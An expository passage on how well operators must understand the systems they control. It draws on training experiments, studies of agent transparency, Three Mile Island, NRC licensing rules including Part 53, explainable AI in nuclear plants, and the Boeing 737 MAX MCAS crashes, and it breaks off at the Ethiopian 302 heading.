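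Morris's doctoral dissertation on the experiment, *Human Problem Solving in Process Control* (1983), reports that the group with both kinds of instruction also learned how the principles related to the procedures, but produced no more than the other groups. This makes it less likely that the principles failed to help because participants did not see how they applied. Morris recommended putting effort into good procedures, being selective about theory, and helping operators use the knowledge they already have.

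Several other experiments agreed with this one, which on its own would be weak evidence that no difference exists. *On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985), a review of research on mental models, cites five studies of process control in which explicitly teaching theory failed to improve performance and sometimes made it worse. It reports a similar pattern in electronics, including a 1959 study in which technicians knew the most theory and were worst at finding faults immediately after their training. Three years later, the same technicians knew less theory but were better at finding faults. This shows that they could get better at the job while forgetting theory, but not that forgetting it helped, because they had also gained three years' experience.

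In two process-control studies, scores on tests of fundamental understanding did not correlate significantly with how well people controlled the process. An earlier review of seven studies of electronics troubleshooting likewise found no correlation between job performance and scores on tests of theory and job knowledge. If the same was true of boilers, answers to New Zealand's licensing questions on the strength of components did little to predict which candidates would notice low water. But these studies compared people who had all received some training, so such tests might still identify a candidate who knows nothing.

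The simulations were also much simpler than working plants. Jelsma and Bijlstra (1990), in *Process*, warned that this could make the results less valid. They built a more realistic simulation of a distillation column, with an interface based on a real control room. They still accepted that traditional operator training gave too much weight to theory.

### Diagnosing faults that nobody has practised

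An operator can follow a procedure without knowing why it works, but someone must have foreseen the fault to write the procedure. Supporters of deeper understanding expect it to help with new faults, for which no procedure exists.

In *Diagnosis of Plant Failures from a Control Panel* (1977), Shepherd and colleagues trained people to identify failures in a chemical plant from its instrument readings. One group received no background, and another received a simplified account of how the plant worked. A third group received that account and a set of diagnostic rules, such as first locating the general area of the failure and then checking the control loops there. All three did about equally well on the faults they had practised. On new faults, the group with the rules did best, and the group given only the account did no better than the group given no background.

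The rules told trainees how to use their knowledge of the plant to narrow down the possible faults, without listing the steps for any particular fault. Rouse and Morris similarly concluded from their review that theory had increased people's knowledge but had not improved their performance, because of its form or the lack of guidance in using it. In studies of problem solving and word puzzles, people often failed to apply a helpful clue or analogy until someone told them it was relevant.

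A later experiment did find an advantage for system knowledge. Hockey, Sauer and Wastell gave two groups six hours of training on a simulation of a spacecraft's cabin air system. The training emphasised knowledge of the system for one group and procedures for the other. Both groups then ran the simulation for three hours, with loud noise during the middle hour. The group trained in system knowledge controlled the cabin air better, especially when faults were complex or less familiar. It did no better on the lower-priority tasks that participants had to handle at the same time.

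System knowledge helped with unfamiliar faults in the cabin air system but not in PLANT, and the experiments differed in too many ways to establish why. One likely reason is the content of the instruction. "If this valve sticks, that tank will overflow" suggests an action, whereas an operator who knows only a general relationship between flow and level still has to work out the valve setting. Time also matters. The *Star Trek* panel did not change while people reasoned about it, but a running process does, so an operator who has to derive each action from principles may finish too late.

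How people practised may also explain part of the difference. Shepherd (1992), in *Training Process Control Skills*, argued that operators develop skill by applying knowledge to practical problems, so trainers should plan theory and practice together. Many companies instead taught theory in one classroom block and left trainees to apply it later, on a simulator or the plant itself. Shepherd thought companies overused classroom theory partly because it was easy to timetable and they could prepare it easily by simplifying the chemistry and physics behind the plant's design.

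Shepherd also wanted instructors to assess how trainees reached a diagnosis, as well as whether it was right. On a practised fault such as a pump failure, a trainee who recognises the pattern of lights and one who reasons from the readings to the pump will both give the right answer, so an examiner who records only answers cannot tell them apart. Only the second trainee has a method that will transfer to a fault outside the training programme.

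People may also fail because they look at the wrong things. Rouse and Morris cited an experiment in which people had to detect failures in a system under automatic control. Those who had earlier learned to detect failures while controlling the system by hand did better than those who had only monitored it. The experimenters concluded that manual control had taught the first group which signs to use. This supports Bainbridge's view that operators learn a process by acting on it, although another study in the same review seemed at first to show almost the opposite.

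### Displays that show what the machine intends

A designer can display what a machine is doing instead of teaching the operator to infer it. An early version was the predictor display, which uses a model of the system to show where the system is heading. Such displays improve control. This may be because the operator's mental model was poor, or because the operator had a good model but could not judge quantities such as acceleration by eye. Rouse and Morris discussed a study whose data fitted the second explanation, though the study was not designed to decide between the two. If that explanation is right, a display can improve performance by giving the operator better information about the system's present state, without improving the operator's understanding of how the system works.

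When the machine is an automated agent that proposes plans, the operator has to decide whether to accept them. Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, studied this decision with a simulated team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a best and a second-best plan. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The lowest level showed the agent's plans, the next added its reasoning, and the highest added projected outcomes and their uncertainty.

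The agent's first recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions, so someone who always accepted it would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time. As the display showed more, participants were better at both accepting sound recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. They did not take longer to respond, and neither their own ratings nor objective measures showed any increase in workload. Earlier experiments had found that greater transparency required more time and effort, so the lack of an increase here may depend on the design of the display.

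The kind of error also limits how far the result generalizes. The agent went wrong because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, which participants could compare with its plan. A display of the agent's reasons helps with that comparison because it lets the operator see that the agent has left something out. It would help much less if the agent misread its sensors and reasoned correctly from the false reading, because the operator would see a sensible argument for a wrong plan. The error rate of three in eight is also far higher than anyone would accept in a safety-critical system. An operator who sees one bad recommendation in a thousand has less reason to keep reading the explanations and little practice in rejecting them.

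In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 controlled experiments and found that transparency tended to improve performance and situation awareness, meaning the operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, without adding to mental workload. This pattern held mainly when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. Results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had integrated the extra information into the main display. A regulator would therefore need to see a display tested with its intended operators, including cases in which the agent is wrong, rather than assume that it helps because it reveals more.

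### Asking operators whether they understand

Asking operators whether they understand a device is easy but unreliable, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand the way things work. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this the illusion of explanatory depth and measured it in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*. They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the devices.

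The illusion was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, including facts, film plots and procedures such as baking biscuits. People who try to recall a recipe soon discover whether they know the steps, but they can look at a familiar machine and feel that its workings are obvious. This suggests that operators judge their knowledge of a shutdown procedure more accurately than their knowledge of how the shutdown system works. Most participants were university students describing household objects, so the size of the effect may differ among trained operators describing their own plant.

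Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion strongest for devices with visible mechanisms, and suggested that people mistake what they can see of a device for knowledge they have. A transparency display might have the same effect. An operator who watches an agent's reasons appear on a screen all day could come to believe they can predict the agent, and would discover that they can't only when the screen failed or the agent met an unusual case. Questionnaires that ask operators whether a display helped them understand would not detect this false confidence.

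Self-assessment can also underestimate what an operator knows. Rouse and Morris cited evidence that experts rely on abstract patterns instead of the step-by-step accounts that beginners give, and doubted that experts could always put this knowledge into words. A skilled operator might therefore explain a fault poorly and still handle it. *A Simulator and Training Technique for Diagnosing Plant Failures from Control Panels* (1975) points out that asking people to describe their thinking as they work is also problematic, because they have to report the information one item at a time even if they did not take it in that way.

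People can also keep a wrong idea after learning the right one. Studies of physics students found that many still believed a moving object must have a force pushing it, even after college courses had taught them otherwise. Everyday experience seldom contradicts that belief. An operator's mistaken idea about a machine could persist in the same way if normal operation never exposes it, and the operator could still pass a written exam by repeating what the course taught.

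A better test gives the operator a fault that was not in the training and records what they check, expect to see and do. The broken phaser bank is a small example of such a test, and nearly everyone who had passed the quiz on the model would have failed it.

### Which knowledge, for which task

For routine operation, the experiments give little reason to require more than well-practised procedures. Kieras and Bovair gave the example of the telephone, which almost anyone can use without knowing how the exchange works, because the procedure is short and the task makes it obvious. Knowing how a device works helps when people are learning to use an unfamiliar one, have partly forgotten a procedure, want to use the device for something new, or have to keep it running despite a fault.

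In those situations, operators need to know what is connected to what, what each control changes, and what each indicator does and does not measure. They also need rules for narrowing down a fault and practice applying them to faults they have not seen before. The case for general theory is weak for operators at the controls, but none of these experiments tested the engineers who write the procedures or design the plant. For people who supervise an automated agent, the evidence supports showing the agent's reasons and uncertainty, provided they have independent information to check its advice against.

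The size of the benefit is much less certain than its direction. The panel experiments used small groups of volunteers on a harmless device, and even people given the explanation made mistakes in about a fifth of the tests. That rate is far above the failure rates of one in 100 or one in 10,000 that matter when designers claim credit for operator action.

Much of the operator's difficulty also came from the panel's design. The secondary accumulator was hard to diagnose because it had no indicator light. A light would have shown the failure, and an automatic switch to the working accumulator would have removed the task. A reliable lamp marked "phaser bank failed" would probably have helped more with the fault that defeated both groups than another 19 minutes of instruction.

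## Three Mile Island and the rules for nuclear control rooms

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and drained cooling water from the plant's second reactor for more than two hours. The valve's lamp in the control room showed only whether the opening mechanism had electrical power, not whether the valve was open. The operators thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

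Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant. A presidential commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny expected the release to have a negligible effect on physical health. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), concluded that equipment failures started the accident and that the operators' actions made it serious. It traced those actions to poor training, unclear procedures, the design of the control room, and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents.

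### What the operators saw

In a reactor of this type, pumps drive water through the core under enough pressure to keep it liquid. That water heats a second circuit, which makes steam for the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, part water and part steam, controls the pressure in the first circuit, and a relief valve at its top opens if the pressure rises too far. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor itself, so operators inferred it from the level in the pressuriser, which is a good guide in normal operation.

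Just after four in the morning, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor circuit rose, the relief valve opened, and eight seconds into the accident the reactor shut down automatically. Its fuel still needed cooling because radioactive decay continued to produce heat. At thirteen seconds, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close. The control system cut power to the valve and its indicator lamp went out, but the valve stayed open.

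Cutting the power normally closed the valve, so the operators had good reason to trust the lamp. But one plant procedure treated a temperature above 93 degrees Celsius in the valve's drain pipe as a sign that the valve was open, and recorded readings reached 141. A valve had been leaking for weeks, however, and the pipe was often close to that limit. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, also knew the valve had just released steam and expected the pipe to take time to cool. The gauges for the tank that collected the discharge would have given clearer evidence, but they were out of sight behind the main panel.

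About two minutes in, the low pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which forced some 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor circuit. The water level in the pressuriser kept rising. The operators had learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without its cushion of steam they could lose control of the pressure and damage the system. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, told the commission that the rising level had made him believe the pumps were adding too much water. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, he shut one down and throttled the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

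The water level in the pressuriser was rising because water elsewhere in the circuit had begun to boil. At a normal pressure of about 2,150 pounds per square inch (psi), water boils at about 340°C, so coolant at 300°C is 40 degrees below boiling. If a leak lowers the pressure to 1,100 psi, the boiling point drops to about 291°C, and coolant at 300°C starts turning to steam. The steam takes up far more room than water and pushes the remaining water up into the pressuriser, towards the open valve. The level reading can therefore rise while the reactor is losing water. The panel showed pressure and temperature, but nothing on it combined the two to warn that the coolant was boiling.

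The commission thought the crew should have inferred a leak from the falling pressure at a steady temperature. But it found that the training simulator run by Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, could not reproduce a rising pressuriser level together with falling pressure, so no operator could have practised for that combination there.

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms eventually ran more than two and a half hours behind. The crew also discovered that two valves on the backup water supply to the steam generators were shut, and opened them eight minutes into the accident. A maintenance tag had been covering one of the lamps that showed the valves were shut. The commission judged that the delay in opening them mattered mainly because it distracted the crew.

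After about an hour the main coolant pumps began to shake, because they were pumping a mixture of steam and water. The operators shut down two of them and, at 5:41, the other two, because the shaking could wreck the pumps and perhaps open a new leak. They believed the reactor was full of water, in which case natural circulation would have taken over. But the pumps had been pushing enough of the mixture through the core to cool it, and without them the top of the core boiled dry. At 6:22 the crew closed a backup valve in the relief line, which stopped the leak. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it. The crew did not restore steady cooling until the evening.

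The best evidence that the displays and training misled the crew is that operators at another plant had already made the same mistake. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling when the pressuriser level rose. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, before it did any damage. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, and asked the company to send operators clear instructions, but it had not done so by March 1979. Since two separate crews misread the same instruments in the same way, replacing individual operators is unlikely to solve the problem.

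### Perrow's argument that some accidents are incomprehensible

The sociologist Charles Perrow expanded a paper he wrote for the commission into a book, *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, in which parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see. The other is tight coupling, in which events follow one another quickly and leave no slack for recovery. In such systems, small failures will eventually combine in a way no one foresaw, and for a critical period the people in charge will be unable to understand what is happening. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds interactions. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

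Events later that day fit this description. At 1:50 p.m., hydrogen produced by the damaged fuel burned inside the containment building, and the pressure there jumped. People in the control room heard a thud, which they attributed to a ventilation damper, and suspected a faulty instrument when they saw the pressure reading. The burn was not generally recognised until late the next day.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins replied in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001) that management failures explain the accident well enough, above all the failure to pass on what people already knew. Davis-Besse supports his argument, since engineers had described the crucial misunderstanding a year before the accident. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, objected on different grounds. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic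 control, which are complex and fast-moving but have few serious accidents, and attributed this record to constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let the person with the most relevant knowledge decide. Perrow's defenders answer that a good record so far does not rule out a rare combination of failures.

Perrow was right that the crew could not make sense of the accident for more than two hours, but that does not mean the accident was unavoidable. A lamp wired to the valve's actual position, or a one-page instruction about the pressuriser, would probably have prevented it. But designers cannot count on finding every such flaw beforehand. If some failures will baffle a competent crew, emergency procedures that begin with a diagnosis are dangerous.

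### Procedures that do not wait for a diagnosis

Before 1979, most emergency procedures were written for particular events, such as a broken pipe or a loss of feedwater. The crew had to identify the event before turning to the matching instructions, so if they misidentified it, they followed the wrong procedure.

After the accident, the NRC required plants to rewrite their procedures, and groups of reactor owners developed symptom-based versions. Plants with Westinghouse reactors, for example, monitor six safety functions in order of priority: keeping the chain reaction shut down, cooling the core, removing heat through the steam generators, protecting the reactor vessel, protecting the containment building, and maintaining the amount of coolant. For each function, the crew uses instrument readings to answer a short series of yes-or-no questions. The answers determine a colour, which shows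 how urgent the problem is, and the procedure for restoring the function.

At Three Mile Island, the decisive symptom would have been the margin between the coolant's temperature and its boiling point. If the coolant is at 300 degrees and its boiling point is 291, there is no margin left, so the crew must keep the emergency pumps running. A high level in the pressuriser is not enough to justify cutting the flow. The crew do not need to know which valve or pipe is leaking and can look for the leak while the pumps keep the core covered.

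These procedures are meant to keep the core safe even if a trained and licensed crew misunderstands the plant for a while. Crews still have to understand a good deal. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, observed crews from two plants in 38 runs of difficult simulated accidents. In a number of cases the procedures did not fully cover the situation, and the crews coped because they worked out for themselves what was happening and planned a response. Symptom-based procedures also depend on correct readings. If the pressure gauge had been wrong at Three Mile Island, the calculated margin would have been wrong too.

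### Checking the control room

The NRC also ordered changes to the control rooms. Plants had to compare them with human factors guidelines, and record and assess every departure. They also had to install a direct indication of whether relief valves were open and a safety parameter display, which shows the few readings that define the plant's state in one place so that operators don't have to gather them from a wall of instruments. These requirements survive in the NRC's newest rules. The eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* still requires designers to display a minimum set of safety parameters, with trends, and gives relief valve position as an example of what the plant must show directly.

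Each shift also gained a technical adviser with a degree in engineering or science, or the equivalent, whose job was to stand back from the controls and assess the whole plant. The adviser had to be able to reach the control room within ten minutes. Frederick throttled the emergency pumps less than five minutes into the accident, so an adviser who took the full ten minutes would have arrived too late to influence that decision but would have had about two hours to reverse it.

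For new designs and major changes, the NRC reviews both the control room and the process used to design it. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), known as NUREG-0711, describes the review that NRC staff use. The review has twelve elements, from planning to monitoring operators in the working plant.

To plan for closing the backup valve when a relief valve sticks open, for example, the designer first reviews operating experience, which in 1978 should have included the incident at Davis-Besse. The designer then decides whether to assign the job to a person or an automatic system. If it goes to a person, task analysis identifies what the operator must be able to do: tell that the relief valve is open, find the control for the backup valve, and close it before too much water escapes. The designer also checks whether the plant's risk assessment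 relies on this action, because such actions need closer study. The results determine how many people the shift needs and what the displays, procedures and training must contain.

Reviewers then check that the displays and controls supply everything identified as necessary in the task analysis and follow the guidelines in NUREG-0700, whose latest revision is *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara and Fleger, 2020). Under these guidelines, displays should show what equipment is actually doing rather than what it has been commanded to do. Operators should be able to use a reading without conversion or arithmetic, and to tell when an instrument has failed. Alarms should be ranked by importance so that minor ones do not obscure the rest. The panel at Three Mile Island failed on most of these points.

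A control room can satisfy every guideline and still confuse operators when they use all of it together. The last major check before the plant enters service is therefore a human factors validation, which tests the finished system with representative operators in realistic conditions. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) gave the NRC a method for this test. Crews work through normal operations, equipment faults and accidents on a full simulator, while evaluators record whether the plant stays within safe limits, how well the crews understand its state and how heavy their workload is.

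Such a test can expose serious design errors but is poor at measuring rare ones. If ten crews all handle an accident correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because crews with that failure rate would produce ten successes in a row about one time in twenty. Validation would probably have caught the misleading lamp if the scenarios had included a stuck valve.

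### What a reactor operator has to know

Everyone at the controls on 28 March held an NRC licence. The commission found that a candidate could fail the sections of the licensing examination on emergency procedures and still pass on the overall average. In 1980 the NRC added heat transfer, fluid flow and thermodynamics to the examination, raised the overall pass mark to 80 per cent, and required at least 70 per cent in every section.

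The current rules are in Part 55 of the NRC's regulations, available in full in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its federal rules. Like New Zealand's boiler regulations, they list what a candidate must know, but in far more detail. The written examination samples 14 subjects, including reactor theory, how control and safety systems fail, emergency procedures, and the reasons for the plant's operating limits. The examination for senior operators, who direct the others, adds seven more, including assessing the plant's condition and selecting the right procedure.

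The experiments on operating devices gave little support to teaching general theory, but the crew at Three Mile Island needed one specific piece of thermodynamics. They had to know that falling pressure makes hot water boil, and to connect that fact to two dials and a level gauge. An abstract question about boiling points would not show whether a candidate can make that connection under stress.

The operating test comes closer, because it requires the applicant "to demonstrate an understanding of and the ability to perform" a sample of 13 kinds of task, such as explaining the significance of instrument readings, responding to alarms and controlling the plant in an emergency. The test consists of a walk through the plant and a session usually held on a simulator of that plant. Applicants must also have made at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity, on the plant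 or the simulator. Plants may write their own examinations, but the NRC must approve them.

Part 55 requires plants to test their simulators for as long as they use them and to correct any mismatch with the real plant. A simulator must reproduce the accidents "to which the simulator has been designed to respond", so it could meet the standard and still leave out an accident that its designers had not considered. The Babcock & Wilcox simulator omitted the Three Mile Island accident for this reason.

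### Part 53 and plants that do not need the operator

In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, an alternative set of rules for new reactors. The rules are optional and took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. They make it an explicit part of the licence whether a plant secures its operators' understanding or removes the need for it. The eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* divides plants into "interaction-dependent" ones, where safety may rely on people acting correctly in an accident, and "self-reliant" ones, where it does not.

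The eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* lists five criteria that a design must meet to be classified as self-reliant. The plant must meet its safety limits with no credit for operator action, and the risk assessment and the division of work between people and machines must both confirm this. People must not be an important part of the backup protection. The most demanding criterion is that the plant's safety features must not need manual help when equipment fails, and no credible human error may disable them.

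Three Mile Island shows why that criterion is necessary. Its emergency pumps were automatic and worked properly until an operator turned them down. Under Part 53, a designer who automated the pumps would also have to show that a confused operator could not defeat them, or that the core would stay cool if one did. Some designers hope to meet this requirement with small reactors that lose heat through their walls fast enough to need no pumps. Whether a design meets the criterion depends heavily on which errors the analysts consider credible. An analyst in 1978 who had not heard about Davis-Besse might well have ruled out trained operators throttling the emergency cooling during a leak.

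The classification changes how the NRC licenses operators. Those at a self-reliant plant work under a general licence, which takes effect without anyone applying for it or receiving a document, according to the NRC's *Part 53* summary. It covers employees whose jobs may involve the reactor controls, but only at the plant where they work. Under the eCFR text, the NRC can suspend it for an individual who breaks the rules. The plant trains and examines these operators itself. The table compares the three arrangements, using Part 55, the eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program* for interaction-dependent plants, and the eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* for self-reliant ones.

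| | Part 55 | Part 53, interaction-dependent | Part 53, self-reliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's licence | Individual | Individual | General |
| Content of first examination | Sampled from listed subjects and tasks | Sampled from what the job at that plant requires | Sampled from what the job at that plant requires |
| NRC's role in first examination | Approves each examination | Approves the programme and each examination | Approves the programme and may attend |
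| Re-examination | Written every two years, operating test every year | At least every two years | At intervals set in the approved programme |

Neither kind of Part 53 plant has a fixed list of examination subjects like the one in Part 55. This makes sense for designs that may have no pressuriser and no water, and under NRC guidance reviewers should expect examinations tailored to the operators' role at each plant. But a designer who overlooks a way for the plant to fail may also leave it out of the examination. Part 53 offers some protection by requiring both kinds of plant to let operators shut the reactor down immediately and to have someone with engineering expertise available for situations that the procedures and training do not cover. A self-reliant plant therefore still has people who are expected to understand it, even though its safety analysis does not rely on their actions.

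These arrangements may not last. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the NRC issued Part 53 during a "wholesale revision" of its regulations that the president had ordered. In a policy statement, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society has asked the NRC to keep at least the human factors rules and guidelines that followed Three Mile Island.

### Artificial intelligence and the operator

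According to an NRC paper written during the drafting of Part 53, NRC staff expected developers of new reactors to rely more on autonomous operation, including for equipment important to safety. The finished rule defines automation broadly, as any device or system that carries out all or part of a task. Its design requirements call for displays of the plant's condition and a clear division of work between people and automation, but they do not require the automation to give reasons for what it does.

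Older quality assurance rules are a bigger obstacle to machine learning. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025) points out that US plants must document the design of safety-critical software, test it thoroughly and be able to trace its logic. Nobody can easily trace how a large language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, reaches a recommendation. The paper says this has largely confined AI in nuclear plants to roles that do not affect safety. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a network compute, might eventually help a regulator with this problem, but it would be of little use to an operator with a few minutes to decide whether to trust a recommendation.

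Najar and Wang (2026), in *Explainable AI Models for Enhancing Operator Reliability During Reactor Design-Based Accidents*, propose using data on radioactive substances to identify faults quickly during an accident, with explanations to support the operator's decisions. A correct diagnosis at Three Mile Island would have let the crew close the backup valve two hours earlier. But symptom-based procedures exist because diagnoses can be wrong, and software can misdiagnose too. An operator could safely use the software's diagnosis to find a leak, provided they never turn off the cooling because of it.

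Idaho National Laboratory (2024) has worked on checking whether explanations of an AI's results suit the people who receive them. Its researchers first compute measures of an explanation's quality, such as its stability. They then show the results and these measures to plant staff with different jobs and levels of expertise, ask how the staff interpret them, and adapt the display. This should show which explanations staff misread, but not whether staff can catch the AI's mistakes.

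In *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?*, Taylor, Jay and colleagues (2022) gave 16 industry stakeholders scenarios, asked what information they would want, and compared the answers with the way people explain things to each other. Sixteen interviews can uncover needs that designers had missed, but they cannot show how common those needs are or whether meeting them improves safety.

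Taylor also co-wrote *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022), which proposes a design for robots that inspect nuclear sites. The paper draws on earlier principles that Luckcuck wrote with staff of the British nuclear regulator, under which autonomous components should be "as transparent and verifiable as possible". In the design, machine learning handles only narrow jobs such as recognising objects in camera images. A separate program makes the main decisions by applying written plans to a list of explicit statements about the robot's surroundings, such as "there is an obstacle ahead". Because all information passes through this program, it can record which statement triggered which plan.

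The example is a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste. An operator can ask why it went to one waypoint instead of another, and the software answers from its record. A nuclear inspector can also ask why the rover cannot go to a spot too close to a waste drum. The software then simulates the instruction without moving the rover and reports the rule that blocks it. Questions like the inspector's let people probe the rover's limits before an accident. The researchers had not yet built the design, so the paper offers no evidence on whether operators would understand such a rover better.

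The rover's record would not show that a reading was false, for example if the camera software mistook a shadow for an obstacle. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest sending the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle along with the explanation, so that the operator can check whether the obstacle is real. The crew at Three Mile Island could have made a similar check only by walking round to the back of the panel.

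## The Boeing 737 MAX and the rules for flight decks

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off the coast of Java on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both planes were nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and all 346 people on the two flights died. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down. In its safety analysis, Boeing relied on pilots to counter such a malfunction, but their manual did not mention MCAS.

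Two official reviews examined how this happened. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had expected pilots to react in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the certification in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

### What MCAS did

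A 737 pilot raises or lowers the nose in two ways. Pulling or pushing the control column moves the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the tail. Trimming tilts the whole horizontal tail surface, the stabiliser, so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant pulling or pushing. Thumb switches on the control wheel drive the electric trim motor, and a large wheel beside each pilot's knee turns as the stabiliser moves. If the stabiliser tilts far enough nose-down, a pilot pulling on the column can no longer hold the nose up.

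The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in bigger housings. At a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, the engines and their housings pushed the nose up and made the control column feel too light to meet certification rules. Boeing added MCAS to correct this by moving the stabiliser to push the nose down.

MCAS could act only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. If the angle of attack exceeded a threshold, it moved the stabiliser by up to about 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so the full movement took just over nine seconds. Once the angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back. A pilot could interrupt it at any time with the thumb switches, but if the measured angle was still above the threshold five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS started again.

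The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down as long as the flaps were up, however often the pilot corrected it. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped automatic nose-down trim, a protection familiar to pilots. Boeing bypassed it for MCAS, which had to work while the pilot was pulling.

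### How MCAS grew and left the manual

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never fly, and let it move the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after flight tests showed that the aircraft handled poorly near the stall, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. Control surfaces have less effect at low speeds, so Boeing raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. MCAS could now act in ordinary flight, including the minutes after take-off.

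Boeing analysed failures using Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added the low-speed function, and the aircraft entered service with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. The NTSB reports that pilots did reassess the hazard in a simulator after the 2016 change, but Boeing did not change the hazard's classification.

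The FAA was poorly placed to notice. Boeing had scattered the description of MCAS across several documents, and the FAA had delegated the relevant safety documents to a Boeing unit that certifies on the agency's behalf. That unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had 45.

A draft of the flight crew operating manual described MCAS. Boeing removed the description in early 2016, around the time of Revision D, without a formal process for getting specialists in fields such as human factors to agree. The FAA does not approve this manual, and the FAA board that set pilot training was not fully aware of what MCAS did.

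Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to move to the MAX after a short course without simulator sessions. FAA staff worried that the combined changes might call for more training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for evaluating the changes together and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this argument in January 2016.

### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali fitted the Lion Air aircraft with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The fault first appeared on that night's flight to Jakarta. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, which is a stall warning, and the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The captain handed over control, compared the instruments and decided that his own were wrong.

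Once the flaps were up, the aircraft kept pitching down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, pointed out that it was diving. The captain noticed the automatic trim and turned off the electric trim motor with two cutout switches. He switched it back on, saw the problem return, and turned it off for the rest of the flight. The crew flew to Jakarta trimming by hand. The captain's written report mentioned the disagreeing instruments but not the shaking control column, the trim problem or the cutout switches.

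The next morning a different crew took off with the same fault. The column shook from lift-off, and the first officer called out the speed and then the altitude disagreement. The captain asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. As the flaps finished retracting, MCAS tilted the stabiliser by 2.3 degrees in ten seconds. The captain trimmed back and asked for the flaps to be extended again.

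MCAS could not act while the flaps were out. The crew retracted them after almost two minutes, and MCAS resumed. Over the next six minutes it pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain trimmed against it each time. Meanwhile, the first officer searched the handbook for the airspeed checklist, read it aloud and answered air traffic control, which kept giving the crew new headings.

About a minute before the crash, the captain handed control to the first officer, who trimmed for only a second or two on most attempts, while some MCAS commands lasted eight seconds. The force needed to pull back the column rose from 65 pounds to more than 90, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

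The crew could have noticed the trim wheel turning, but an older system, speed trim, also turns the wheel in normal manual flight, so the movement alone did not indicate a fault. Pilots had learned to recognise a runaway stabiliser by its continuous movement, whereas this movement stopped whenever the captain pressed his switch. The best clue was that the trouble had eased with the flaps out, but it meant little to a crew who did not know MCAS existed.

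### Ethiopian Airlines 302

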